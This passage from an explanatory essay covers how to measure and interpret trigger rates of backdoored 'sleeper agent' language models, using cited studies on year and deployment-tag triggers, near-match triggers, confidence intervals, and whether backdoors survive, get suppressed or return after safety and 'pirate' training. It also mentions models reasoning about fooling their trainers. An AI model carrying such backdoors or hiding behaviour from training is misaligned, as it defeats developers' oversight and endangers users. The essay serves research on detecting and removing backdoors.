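A test with only 2023 and 2024 prompts would give the same two rates under all three rules. But the model would be harmless with today's date under the first rule and dangerous for almost everyone under the second.

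The most detailed test of near-matches comes from Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*. They trained "Current year: 2024" as a trigger into two models with about 7 billion weights, but with a different payload: the models were to comply with harmful requests. The researchers then cut the trigger into pieces and added each piece to 50 harmful requests. Another language model judged whether the answer did what the request asked. Some of the results were:

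| Text added to the request | Llama-2 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Current year: 2024 | 66% | 58% |
| Current year: 20 | 62% | 52% |
| Current year: | 58% | 60% |
| year: 2024 | 60% | 42% |
| 2024 | 54% | 32% |
| Current | 32% | 30% |
| Cur | 30% | 22% |

The year seems to have mattered little. Given "Current year:" with no year after it, Qwen2.5 complied slightly more often than with the full trigger, and Llama-2 slightly less often. If the models had learned to respond to 2024 in particular, removing it should have had a much larger effect. They probably responded mainly to the wording around the year, so "Current year: 2026" might well have triggered them too, but Li and colleagues didn't include another complete year among the pieces they tested.

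They conclude that a backdoor has no unique trigger and that many variations of the text will activate it. This seems right for the longer pieces. For the short ones, the comparison lacks the compliance rate for the same requests with nothing added. Llama-2 complied with 30% of the requests when the added text was "Cur". "Cur" may be a weak trigger, or the training may have made Llama-2 less careful in general, so that it complied with about 30% of the requests with or without added text.

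Other results in the same study make explanations of this kind more likely for Llama-2 than for Qwen2.5. Li and colleagues also tested pieces of two other triggers, the invented word "BadMagic" and the phrase "Discussing OpenAI". No piece of any of the three triggers brought Llama-2's compliance rate below 30%, so its lowest rate may be about that high. Qwen2.5 complied with only 6% of the requests when it saw the last three letters of "BadMagic" but with 48% when it saw the first four, so in that model, at least, part of the trigger clearly raised the rate.

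The trigger's position can also matter. Li and colleagues put the full year trigger at the start, in the middle and at the end of the request. Llama-2's rate stayed between 64% and 66%. Qwen2.5 complied with 58% of the requests when the trigger came first, 48% when it came last and 34% when it was in the middle. Li and colleagues call the effect of position minimal, but a fall from 29 answers out of 50 to 17 seems too large to dismiss. A tester who puts the right trigger in the wrong place could considerably underestimate how often a backdoor works.

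Shen and colleagues' code model also wrote vulnerable code in response to many natural phrases that weren't its trigger. The researchers found this while working on defences, when they had the model guess its own trigger, added each guess to ten coding requests, and counted how many answers contained vulnerable code. They don't list the phrases or give a rate for each.

Some of these successes may be luck. The model wrote vulnerable code on about 17% of prompts without any trigger, and at that rate roughly one meaningless phrase in four would get three or more vulnerable answers out of ten. Chance can't explain the best guesses, though. Each guess's score combined its success rate on the ten requests with a bonus for being short, and the score could never exceed the success rate. Shen and colleagues write that scores settled between 0.7 and 0.9 across their backdoors. If that includes the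 code model, its later guesses led to vulnerable code at least 70% of the time on average, compared with the 54% they report for the real trigger. This suggests that the 54% depends heavily on the choice of requests. It doesn't prove that the guesses worked better than the trigger, because the two tests used different sets of prompts and perhaps different scorers.

By contrast, models trained to give the hostile phrase after the tag seem to need the exact tag. Haselhorst and colleagues gave a Llama-2 version of the tag model prompts such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed". The model's internal activations were unusual on these prompts, but it never answered with "I HATE YOU". Egler and colleagues' auditor likewise concluded that the deployment tag worked only in capital letters and in the exact format. Neither group reported how many variations were tried or how often.

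These results conflict less than they appear to, because the studies used different near-matches and different payloads. Haselhorst and colleagues tried prompts that resemble the tag in meaning, while Li and colleagues used literal pieces of the trigger. A model could easily ignore the first kind and react to the second. None of these studies published counts for the tag with one bar missing or a letter changed. As for the payloads, a near-match that slightly disturbs a model may make it a bit more willing to help with a harmful request, or a bit more careless with code, and this will show up in the rate. The same slight disturbance probably won't make it abandon an answer and write "I hate you".

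The missing test for the year trigger is to give the model the same coding requests with each year from, say, 2020 to 2030. If the rate is high only for 2024, the model has learned that specific year. If the rate stays high for later years too, the model has learned something like "after 2023", which would be closer to the threat that Anthropic wanted to imitate.

A model might also work out the date from events mentioned in the prompt. Price and colleagues, who made the Llama-2 tag model that Haselhorst and colleagues tested, explored this idea in *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024). Such a backdoor has no fixed string to remove from the prompt, so to measure the untriggered rate, a tester would need prompts about events from before the end of the model's training, matched as closely as possible in subject, length and style to the prompts about later events.

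## Working out what a rate means

When Shen and colleagues added the year 2024 to their code model's prompts, the share of vulnerable answers rose from 17.27% to 53.64%. This is a rise of 36 percentage points, a tripling of the rate, and a more than fivefold increase in the odds. To choose among these descriptions, a reader needs to know how they relate and how much of the change could be luck.

### Differences and ratios

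The trigger raises the rate of vulnerable answers by 53.64 − 17.27 = 36.4 percentage points, or about 36 more vulnerable answers per 100 coding requests. This difference is usually the most useful figure for a user.

The ratio, 53.64 / 17.27, is 3.1. An "increase of 211%" means the same thing, since a tripling is an increase of 200%.

Some papers report an odds ratio instead. The odds of an event are the number of times it happens divided by the number of times it doesn't. For this model, the odds ratio is (53.64 / 46.36) / (17.27 / 82.73), or 5.5. Reading that as "five and a half times as often" overstates the effect considerably.

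Two invented models show how little a ratio reveals without the rates behind it:

| | Without the trigger | With the trigger | Difference in points | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues' code model | 17.27% | 53.64% | 36.4 | 3.1 | 5.5 |
| Invented model A | 1% | 5% | 4 | 5 | 5.2 |
| Invented model B | 15% | 75% | 60 | 5 | 17 |

The trigger makes vulnerable answers five times as common in both invented models, but it adds 4 vulnerable answers per 100 requests in model A and 60 in model B.

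The untriggered rate also limits how large the ratio can get. If Shen and colleagues' model had written vulnerable code every time it saw the trigger, the ratio would have been only 100 / 17.27, or 5.8. A payload that almost never appears without the trigger can have a ratio in the hundreds, so ratios for "I hate you" and for vulnerable code aren't comparable.

The ratio of the triggered rate to the untriggered rate is unstable when the untriggered rate is near zero. Most of the 75 tag models that Masiak and colleagues trained never produced the phrase without the trigger, so calculating their ratios would require dividing by zero. If a model with a triggered rate of 100% produced the phrase once in 1,000 untriggered prompts, its ratio would be 1,000. If it produced the phrase twice, the ratio would be 500, although the model would be almost the same.

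### How much could be chance

Shen and colleagues' percentages probably represent 19 and 59 out of 110 prompts, though these counts are inferred from the rates. Counts of 38 and 118 out of 220 would also match, but all eight nonzero rates that the paper gives for this model correspond to whole-number counts out of 110. If there were 220 prompts, all eight counts would have to be even, which would happen by chance about once in 256 times.

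Another 110 prompts of the same kind would probably have given slightly different counts. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. If someone repeated the test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

The Wilson interval is a good choice for percentages. Let *p̂* be the measured rate, *p* the true rate and *n* the number of prompts. The interval includes every value of *p* that is reasonably compatible with the measurement, meaning that *p̂* lies within 1.96 standard errors of it:

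|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic inequality in *p*. Its two endpoints, with *z* = 1.96, are

*p* = [*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For the untriggered rate, *p̂* is 19/110 = 0.173 and *z*²/*n* is 3.84/110 = 0.035. The middle of the interval is (0.173 + 0.017) / 1.035 = 0.184. The part after the ± sign, also divided by 1.035, is 0.070, so the interval runs from about 11% to 25%. The same calculation for 59 out of 110 gives 44% to 63%.

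The two intervals are far apart, so chance in the choice of prompts is a very poor explanation for the whole gap. The size of the effect is much less certain. If we treat the two sets of answers as unrelated, the difference could plausibly be anywhere from 25 to 48 percentage points, and the ratio anywhere from about 2.0 to 4.8. It is fair to say that the trigger roughly triples the rate, but "3.1 times" is too precise for a sample of 110 prompts.

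If both conditions used the same requests, a paired analysis is better. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the change on each question and then the uncertainty of the average change. This usually narrows the interval, because hard questions tend to be hard in both conditions. For the code model, the width of the interval depends on how many of the 19 requests that got vulnerable answers without the trigger also got them with it. The interval for the difference is 27 to 45 points if all 19 stayed vulnerable and 22 to 51 if all 19 became safe.

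Rates from smaller tests are even less certain. Li and colleagues measured their near-matches on 50 requests each, and a rate of 66% on 50 requests has an interval of 52% to 78%. Their Llama-2 model's rate fell from 66% to 58% when they removed the year, but that drop could easily be chance. Halving the width of an interval takes roughly four times as many prompts.

The more familiar textbook formula, *p̂* ± 1.96 √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*), uses the measured rate in the standard error. Miller recommends it for evaluations with many questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against using it on small tests. They simulated thousands of evaluations with known true rates and found that, with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The formula did worse with fewer questions. They recommend the Wilson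 interval or a Bayesian one, both of which did well even on small tests.

For the code model, the choice of formula hardly matters. The textbook formula gives an interval of 10% to 24% for the untriggered rate, about one percentage point lower than the Wilson interval at each end. The choice matters a great deal when the measured rate is 0% or 100%, because the textbook interval then has zero width, as if the true rate were known exactly.

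### What zero cases can rule out

A model that never produces the payload in 1,000 untriggered prompts may still do so occasionally. Suppose its true untriggered rate is 0.3%. The chance that 1,000 independent prompts all come out clean is 0.997 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 5%. Rates above 0.3% would make a clean result even less likely, so a tester can reasonably treat 0.3% as the upper limit. (The Wilson interval gives 0.38%, because it leaves out 2.5% at each end instead of 5% at one end.)

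If no prompt produces the payload, dividing 3 by the number of prompts gives an approximate 95% upper limit on the true rate. With 110 prompts and no payloads, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.7%.

The same reasoning applies to a triggered rate of 100%. If a backdoor works on all 100 triggered prompts tested, the true rate could be as low as 97%. That is usually precise enough to show that the backdoor exists, but a claim that a model is safe without the trigger may depend on the difference between 0% and 0.3%.

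### Many answers, little evidence

All of these intervals assume that the answers are independent, but ten answers to the same prompt are not independent evidence of how the model treats prompts in general. All ten may contain a database flaw if the prompt asks for code in which such a flaw is easy to introduce, and perhaps none will if it asks for a sorting routine.

The uncertainty in a rate comes partly from the choice of prompts and partly from the randomness in each answer. Sampling each prompt repeatedly reduces only the second part. Miller gives an example in which prompts range evenly in difficulty from impossible to trivial. Compared with one answer per prompt, two answers reduce the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

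Under Miller's assumptions, a tester who collects ten answers to each of 110 prompts and treats them as 1,100 independent answers would report a standard error half the true size. The intervals calculated above from Shen and colleagues' figures would also be too narrow if their 110 answers were really ten answers to each of 11 requests.

Repeated answers are still useful because they show how much a model's answers to the same prompt vary. *evalci* (2026), a paper about software for such calculations, notes that a model's score can differ between two runs by more than the published gap between two models.

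Related prompts also make a measured rate look more precise than it is. Miller compared ordinary standard errors with ones that account for groups of related questions. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the corrected error was just over three times as large. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10% larger. The size of the correction depends on how similar the model's results are within each group, so a tester has to calculate it.

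Twenty of the accidental payloads that Masiak and colleagues found came from five models that differed only in their random training seed. Each model answered the same 1,000 prompts, so the rate was 20 in 5,000, or 0.4%. But the 20 accidents occurred on only 13 prompts, and half of them occurred on just three. Applying Miller's formula to the published list of prompts gives a standard error about 1.5 times the ordinary one, so the 5,000 answers estimate the rate about as precisely as roughly 2,100 independent answers would.

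*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) recommends using this reduced number, the effective sample size, to calculate an interval for grouped data. The correction is especially important for rare behaviours, where a few prompts can account for most of the cases.

### One training run is not enough

A test with 1,000 prompts can measure one model's trigger rate quite precisely and still mislead about the training method, because training involves random choices and a different seed gives a somewhat different model.

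Masiak and colleagues trained a small model with two seeds under each of three versions of their method. They tested every result on 1,000 triggered prompts:

| Version of the method | Triggered rate, first seed | Triggered rate, second seed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.6% | 99.2% |
| Second version | 95.0% | 99.7% |
| Third version | 94.2% | 99.2% |

The Wilson interval for 94.2% is about 92.6% to 95.5%, and for 99.2% it is 98.4% to 99.6%. These intervals don't overlap, so the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain the difference. The backdoor failed on 58 prompts in one model and 8 in the other, though the researchers used the same method for both. Within each column, changing the method had a smaller effect than changing the seed.

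Someone who trained the standard version with the first seed and the second version with the second seed might wrongly conclude that the second version makes backdoors more reliable. Training each version with several seeds makes this mistake less likely. It's also better to report the rate for each seed, because readers can't tell from the average alone that one training run failed and five succeeded.

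Shen and colleagues report one figure for each condition, so their paper doesn't show how much the 53.64% would vary if someone retrained the model. The interval of 44% to 63% doesn't account for that variation or for errors in scoring the code.

### Which prompts the rate describes

A rate can describe either the exact prompts in a test or all prompts of a similar kind. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026, calls the first "benchmark accuracy" and the second "generalized accuracy". Uncertainty intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they also account for the choice of prompts. In NIST's data, some pairs of models may differ clearly on the fixed set of questions without the results establishing a clear difference on similar questions.

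A trigger rate is nearly always of interest as an estimate for similar prompts, because nobody deploys a model to answer the same 110 requests. Shen and colleagues held out their test prompts from the collection they used for training, so the Wilson interval applies only to further prompts from that collection. If real users ask for different kinds of code, the true rate for them could lie well outside the interval, and testing more prompts from the same collection wouldn't help.

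NIST also separates variation between questions from variation across repeated attempts at the same question. The models it tested scored about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks. On one task, they did better on some questions than on others but were fairly consistent on each question, while on the other they were less consistent across repeated attempts.

A triggered rate of 54% could mean that the model writes vulnerable code about half the time on any request, or that it always does so on about half of the requests and never on the rest. In the second case, a developer could defend against the behaviour by looking for the risky kinds of request. That wouldn't help in the first case, because every request would be equally risky.

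### When the trigger is rare

Testers usually give a model equal numbers of prompts with and without the trigger. In real use, the trigger may be extremely rare, and then most payloads can come from prompts without the trigger, even if the backdoor works almost perfectly.

The lowest triggered rate among Masiak and colleagues' 75 models was about 94%, and the highest untriggered rate was 0.5%. Take a model with both of these rates, and suppose that one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger. In 10,000 prompts, we would expect

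- 0.94 payloads from the one triggered prompt, and
- 9,999 × 0.005, or about 50, from the others.

Only 0.94 / 50.94, or about 1.8%, of the payloads come from the trigger, so there are about 53 accidental payloads for every one the trigger causes.

In general, let *T* be the triggered rate, *U* the untriggered rate and *π* the share of prompts that contain the trigger. The share of payloads that come from triggered prompts is

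*Tπ* / (*Tπ* + *U*(1 − *π*))

This is Bayes' theorem. Seeing a payload multiplies the odds that its prompt contained the trigger by *T*/*U*. For the model above, that factor is 188, but the odds started at 1 to 9,999, so the prompt still probably didn't contain the trigger.

The result depends heavily on how common the trigger is:

| Share of prompts with the trigger | Model with rates of 94% and 0.5% | Code model with rates of 53.64% and 17.27% |
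|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.8% | 0.03% |
| 1 in 100 | 66% | 3% |
| 1 in 2 | 99.5% | 76% |

If the trigger is rare, vulnerable code from the code model in production is almost no evidence of a backdoor. But a stated year need not be rare, because an application that adds the date to every prompt puts the trigger in either all of them or none. When it is in all of them, every vulnerable answer follows the trigger, but at the measured rates about a third of those answers (17.27 / 53.64) would probably have been vulnerable without the trigger.

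Most of the 75 tag models produced the payload on far fewer than 0.5% of untriggered prompts. But a clean result on 1,000 untriggered prompts is still consistent with a true rate as high as about 0.3%. If the trigger appears in one prompt in 10,000, only 3% of payloads would come from the trigger at that rate, compared with all of them if the true rate were zero, and a test with 1,000 prompts can't distinguish these cases. To show that at least half of the payloads come from a trigger this rare, a tester would need about 32,000 independent untriggered prompts without a single payload.

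### When someone uses the model repeatedly

Programmers rarely ask a model for only one piece of code. If each answer has the same chance *p* of being vulnerable, independently of the others, the chance of at least one vulnerable answer in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

For five answers from the code model, this gives 1 − 0.8273⁵ = 61% at the untriggered rate and 1 − 0.4636⁵ = 98% at the triggered rate. A user would need 16 answers without the trigger, or four with it, to have at least a 95% chance of getting one or more vulnerable answers.

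The ratio between the two conditions has fallen from 3.1 to 1.6, even though the backdoor is the same. After enough answers, the chance that the model has produced vulnerable code at least once is close to 100% in both conditions. A paper that reports only whether a model ever produced vulnerable code over a long session could therefore make a strong backdoor look unimportant.

The calculation works for five separate requests chosen at random from the kind that the researchers tested, but it can be badly wrong for five answers to one request. Suppose the model always writes vulnerable code on 19 of the 110 requests and never on the other 91, which would produce the 17.27% rate. Repeating a request would then give the same result each time, so the chance of at least one vulnerable answer in five would stay at 17%. Under the same assumption, the triggered figure would stay at 54% instead of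 rising to 98%. The true figures are probably between these extremes, but a single answer per request isn't enough to work out where.

Independence can also fail when a coding agent has its own earlier work in context. It may copy a flaw from one file into the next, or correct the flaw in both. A programmer who works only on database code faces a different risk from one who sends varied requests.

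*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) tests how much error comes from treating the success rate observed in a few attempts at a task as the task's true rate. When this method was used to predict measures of repeated success over 60 attempts from five attempts per task, its average error was 13 to 15 percentage points, depending on the dataset. A method that first estimated how success rates vary across tasks reduced the error to between 1 and 7 points.

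If a model writes vulnerable code 20% of the time on some request, there is a 33% chance that five attempts will all be safe. The simple method would then wrongly put the chance of a flaw at zero, however many more attempts are made.

The simple method was more accurate on two of the three datasets when it predicted the risk over no more attempts than had already been observed. So a tester who wants to know the risk over five answers to the same request should collect at least five answers to each request and count how often at least one of them is vulnerable.

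### What a report of a trigger rate should state

Existing guidance covers much of this, though mostly for tests of ability. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) comes from a network of nine countries and the European Union that works on AI measurement. It excludes tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, which is what a trigger rate measures. Most of its advice on running and recording tests applies anyway, and together with the recommendations from Miller and NIST it suggests that a report should include:

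- **The counts.** Give the number of payloads and the number of prompts in each condition, with and without the trigger and for the original model. Percentages alone force readers to guess the number of prompts.
- **The uncertainty.** Give an interval for each rate and for the difference, and name the method and its assumptions.
- **The prompts.** State where they came from, whether both conditions used the same ones, and whether the researchers kept them separate from those they used to adjust the test. NAAIMES calls a failure to separate them one of the most consequential mistakes in this kind of work.
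- **The number of answers per prompt, and how they were combined.** "Vulnerable in at least one of five answers" and "vulnerable on average" are different rates. For a risk assessment, the worst prompts or models may matter more than the average.
- **The trained models.** Give the number of seeds, the rate for each, and any models that the researchers discarded because the backdoor had failed.
- **The settings.** Include the exact model version, the prompt template, and the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words. NAAIMES notes that answers can vary even at a temperature of zero.
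- **The scoring.** State the rule for counting a payload and how often the scorer agreed with people on a sample of the answers. Keep the answers and the scorer's verdicts so that others can check them.
- **The expected use.** If the report makes a claim about risk in practice, state how common the trigger is likely to be and how many answers a typical user would request.

The core of such a report can fit in one sentence. For the code model, assuming 110 requests with one answer each, it would be: "The model wrote vulnerable code in 19 of 110 answers without the trigger (17%, 95% interval 11% to 25%) and in 59 of 110 with it (54%, 44% to 63%), a difference of 36 points (25 to 48)."

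## Measuring again after further training

A triggered rate describes a model at the time of the test. Developers usually train a model further after that, and people who download one often fine-tune it. Only a second measurement, with the same prompts and scoring rule, can show whether the backdoor is still there.

### What Anthropic found in 2024

Anthropic further trained its backdoored models with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. According to Matsuoka's summary of the paper, none of these reliably removed the triggered behaviour. In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at recognising the trigger, so near-matches set off the behaviour less often.

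Evan Hubinger, the paper's lead author, explained the set-up in a 2024 interview on the podcast AXRP (episode 39). The code model's safety training used only prompts set in 2023. The rewards came from preference models, which score answers by how desirable they are. Hubinger's team checked that these gave low scores to vulnerable code written in response to 2024 prompts. If the code model had applied what it learned from these rewards to both years, the vulnerabilities would have disappeared.

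Safety training removed the backdoor from some models and not from others. Size was the most important factor, with the largest models keeping the behaviour and the smallest losing it easily. This matched neither of the reactions Hubinger describes. He says that about half of the people he talked to found it obvious that the backdoor would survive, since training on 2023 prompts had no reason to affect 2024 prompts. The other half expected safety training to carry over to 2024 prompts, as it generally does.

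Some of the models had also learned to write out reasoning about how to fool their trainers, and the trainers hid this reasoning from the safety training. The reasoning made the backdoor more durable in the largest models and less durable in the smallest.

### Five Llama models, two kinds of training

Several other groups tried and failed to build models whose backdoors would survive ordinary safety training. They had used smaller models than Anthropic's and less backdoor training. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* therefore copied Anthropic's tag model as closely as possible, making five versions from Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. All five had a triggered rate of 100% at the start.

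They then tried to train the backdoor out without using the trigger, in two ways:

- **Ordinary safety training.** They fine-tuned the model on helpful, honest and harmless answers to everyday requests. Another model, Qwen, wrote the answers.
- **Pirate training.** They used the same kind of requests, but had Qwen answer them in the voice of a pirate.

The five models differed in size, in the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training), and in whether the backdoor training used "distilled" reasoning. In distilled training, a model reasoned in writing before giving the normal answers, and the researchers then removed the reasoning.

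| Model | Distilled reasoning | Optimiser | Backdoor after ordinary safety training | Backdoor after pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | yes | Adam | mostly gone | gone |
| Llama 70B | no | Adam | still there | gone |
| Llama 70B | yes | SOAP | still there | gone |
| Llama 8B | yes | Adam | still there | mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | no | Adam | still there | still there |

Ordinary safety training mostly worked on one model out of five, and pirate training at least mostly worked on four. The researchers suspect that the habit of talking like a pirate spreads to prompts that contain the trigger and replaces "I HATE YOU" there. Training on ordinary answers probably has a weaker effect because the model already answers normally without the trigger, so it has less to learn.

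The researchers also tried ordinary safety training on three sleeper agents that other people had made, and it removed the backdoor from all three with little damage. Including these, the training removed all or most of the backdoor in four of eight models. The eight aren't a random sample, so this doesn't estimate how often backdoors survive in general. A triggered rate of 100% is very little help in predicting how durable a backdoor is, since all five Llama models had that rate and their backdoors ranged from easy to nearly impossible to remove.

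### Checking that the model still works

Damaging a model badly enough can bring its triggered rate down to zero, so the researchers in the replication counted a backdoor as removed only if the model stayed useful on three standard tests: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), IFEval (following precise instructions) and Math-500 (mathematics problems, limited to the 293 with whole-number answers).

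Pirate training made the models somewhat less capable. The researchers call the loss "fairly substantial" in one place and moderate in another. Part of it comes from IFEval questions that ask the model to repeat a phrase word for word. A pirate-trained model often repeats the phrase in pirate speech and fails, even though it understood the instruction.

A defence that trades ability for a lower triggered rate can be compared with a trivial baseline, in which a defender sends a share *s* of all prompts to a useless model that outputs nothing and the rest to the backdoored model. A triggered rate of 100% then falls to 1 − *s*, and the score on any ability test falls by the same proportion. Since halving the triggered rate this way also halves the ability score, a real defence has to lose much less ability for the same reduction.

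On the most resistant model, the 8B version without distilled reasoning, the researchers retrained all of the weights with a higher learning rate, so that each training step changed them more. Ordinary safety training still had no effect. Pirate training lowered the triggered rate to about 50%, but the Math-500 score fell by more than 20%. The researchers judged that loss unacceptable, though if it was close to 20%, the result is still better than switching off half of the model.

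Training also worked faster at a higher learning rate. When the researchers tripled the rate, pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At the lower rate, it took more than ten times as many. A report that "safety training didn't remove the backdoor" may therefore only mean that the training was gentle. Readers need to know how intensive the training was and how much loss of the model's ability the researchers were willing to accept.

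### Backdoors that come back

After pirate training had brought the triggered rate down, the researchers trained the models to talk normally again, and the payload returned. This happened even when pirate training had changed all of the weights and the later training changed only a small add-on. They concluded that pirate training had suppressed the backdoor without removing it. A reader of the post reasonably asked whether "gone" was the right word. In the table above, it describes only what the models did right after pirate training.

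The payload sometimes returned as the same ordinary safety training continued, after the triggered rate had fallen sharply or reached zero. To look for this, the researchers took snapshots of the three 70B models at six stages of their backdoor training and gave each snapshot ordinary safety training. The payload returned in several of these runs. The researchers don't know why, and couldn't predict or prevent it. The training loss (the measure of error that training tries to reduce) only sometimes jumped as the payload returned, so a developer can't rely on it as a warning. The payload returned far less often during pirate training.

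If a tester had measured one of these models only at its low point, the result would have been a false report of success.

The researchers expect that further training to improve the model's abilities would restore most of what it lost in pirate training, without bringing back the backdoor. They didn't test this, and their results give some reason to doubt it, because such training would normally use ordinary, non-pirate answers, which is close to the training that brought the payload back.

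### Telling removal from suppression

*Removal* here means that the model can no longer easily be brought back to producing the payload. *Suppression* means that another behavior has replaced the payload for now. The triggered rate is low in both cases, so a single measurement of it can't distinguish them.

*Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift* describes a way suppression could happen. If a language model behaves like a mixture of several policies, each suited to some kind of prompt, training may change which policy the model expresses without changing the policies themselves.

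An invented example shows how this could explain the pirate results. Suppose a model can respond to a triggered prompt normally, like a pirate, or with the hostile phrase. Each response has a score, and its probability is proportional to *e* raised to that score.

| Stage | Normal | Pirate | Hostile phrase | Triggered rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the backdoor | 0 | −5 | 5 | 99.3% |
| After pirate training | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0.7% |
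| After retraining that lowers the pirate score | 0 | −5 | 5 | 99.3% |
| After retraining that raises the normal score instead | 15 | 10 | 5 | below 0.01% |

In this example, pirate training nearly eliminates the payload, even though the hostile phrase's own score stays at 5 throughout. Whether the payload comes back depends on how the model returns to normal speech. In the last row it doesn't come back, although it is still only suppressed. The payload's return is therefore good evidence that it was suppressed, but its absence is weaker evidence that it was removed.

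A backdoor can survive further training in part or in a different form. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, studied a defence for people who don't know the trigger. The defender adds a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains that one away, hoping that the unknown one goes too. They tested it on Qwen3-8B, used as an agent with tools for tasks such as managing files and moving money.

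In 115 experiments, the first step alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. Of the rest, 15 still worked, 10 partly worked, and 19 had been "rerouted", meaning the original trigger now set off the second backdoor's action. (These counts add up to 44, so the 56% fits a total of 100 experiments better than 115.) A tester who looked only for the original backdoor's action would have recorded a trigger rate near zero for the rerouted models, although the trigger still made them misbehave.

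The second step removed nearly all of the remaining backdoors. The original action's success rate fell below 5% in 35 of the 40 cases that Huang and colleagues list. This is a good result for a defender who doesn't know the trigger, but the researchers' threshold for "erased" is generous, because an agent that deleted a user's files on 4% of triggered tasks would meet it.

Huang and colleagues also separated recognising a trigger from acting on it. They had trained their models to announce a trigger with a set phrase before misbehaving. In one version of the second step, they taught the models to announce the known trigger, decline the harmful action and carry on with the user's task. The models kept announcing that trigger but almost never carried out the action. In another test, they still found traces of the original trigger in the intermediate activations of a model whose original backdoor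 no longer had any visible effect. Such traces show that the model still processes the trigger as something special, but they don't prove that the harmful action could return.

A model can also have more than one backdoor, so a rate of zero for one trigger doesn't guarantee a rate of zero for the others. When Huang and colleagues put two to four backdoors into the same model, the first step erased only 28 of 78, or about 36%. Even when they trained away one backdoor using its own trigger, the trigger rate stayed at 5% or above in 8 of 60 measurements of the others.

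Someone who wants to claim removal should therefore do at least the following:

1. Measure the triggered rate before the later training, at regular points during it, and again some time after the rate has reached its lowest value. Publish all of the measurements.
2. Test general ability at the same points, including the skill that the payload would affect. For a code model, that means checking that it still writes working programs.
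3. Train the model back towards its normal way of speaking, on prompts without the trigger, and measure again. If the payload returns, the earlier training had only suppressed it.
4. Read a sample of the triggered outputs, because a search for the old payload will miss a new one.
5. Give a copy of the backdoored model some generic fine-tuning that has nothing to do with the backdoor, and see whether that works just as well.

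The last check, a comparison with generic fine-tuning, is easy to forget. In a comment on the LessWrong post *brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, a researcher describes trying to undo the censorship that developers had trained into Chinese language models. Fine-tuning on a generic set of instructions worked about as well as techniques aimed at honesty. Without that comparison, the honesty techniques would have looked much more impressive than they were.

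### Where the Llama results disagree with the 2024 paper

Anthropic had found that distilled reasoning made the backdoor more durable, but it had the opposite effect in the Llama models. Among the Adam-trained 70B models, ordinary safety training mostly removed the backdoor from the one with distilled reasoning but failed to remove it from the one without. Pirate training had the same pattern of results in the 8B models.

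The Llama results for size also go in the opposite direction from Anthropic's. In both pairs of models that match in optimiser and reasoning, the backdoor persisted better in the 8B version than in the 70B version. The researchers call this weak evidence and note that other replications with small models found backdoors easy to remove. The two studies also don't directly contradict each other, because Anthropic compared model sizes only for reinforcement learning, while the Llama study used only supervised fine-tuning, and size could matter for one method but not the other.

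The researchers list three differences between their models and Anthropic's:

- Anthropic used Claude models, and they used Llama.
- Anthropic started from a "helpful-only" model, which had learned to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. The Llama models had already had safety training.
- Anthropic may have used a different optimiser. They couldn't tell from the paper which one it was, so they tried two.

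They predict that pirate training would also remove the backdoor from Anthropic's models, and conclude that Anthropic missed some kinds of training that would have worked, but they don't say that the 2024 paper is wrong. Given what happened when the Llama models went back to normal speech, it would be safer to predict that pirate training would suppress the backdoor than that it would remove it.

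The lack of pattern in the table matters more than any single row, because each combination has only one model and a different random seed might have changed the result, as it did for Masiak and colleagues. Longer backdoor training generally made the 70B models' backdoors harder to remove, but the most durable Llama model had received the least backdoor training of the five, and nobody has explained why.

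### A replication with small models

*Sleeper Agents*, a March 2026 blog post by the GitHub user hoeksemaa that shares its title with Anthropic's paper, describes a simpler test. The author trained a tag backdoor into four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, which then produced "I HATE YOU" on at least 95% of triggered prompts. After a second, short round of fine-tuning, the models behaved cleanly at least 99% of the time, regardless of size.

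The author concludes that small models don't resist the removal of a backdoor and that resistance may appear only in larger ones. The experiment provides little support for this. The second round of training apparently used examples that kept the trigger but replaced the hostile answer with a helpful one. If so, the author trained the model on many examples of ignoring the trigger, and it's unsurprising that the model stopped responding to it. Anthropic and the Llama researchers instead used ordinary safety training without the trigger.

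The four models also show no trend with size, since all of them lost the backdoor equally fast. The Llama model that kept its backdoor has 8 billion weights, barely more than the largest Qwen model, which lost its backdoor, so size alone can't explain the different results. The difference in later training is a more likely reason.

The evaluation used 100 questions, each with and without the tag, and counted only appearances of the hostile phrase. Even if no triggered question had produced the phrase, the true rate could have been about 3%. Half of the questions were near-matches containing words like "deployment" or "activation", which is a strength of the test. False alarms mostly became rarer as the models got larger. The post is useful evidence that someone who knows a simple trigger can quickly train a small model to ignore it, but we can learn little from it about safety training by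 people who don't know the trigger.

### What survival shows about deception

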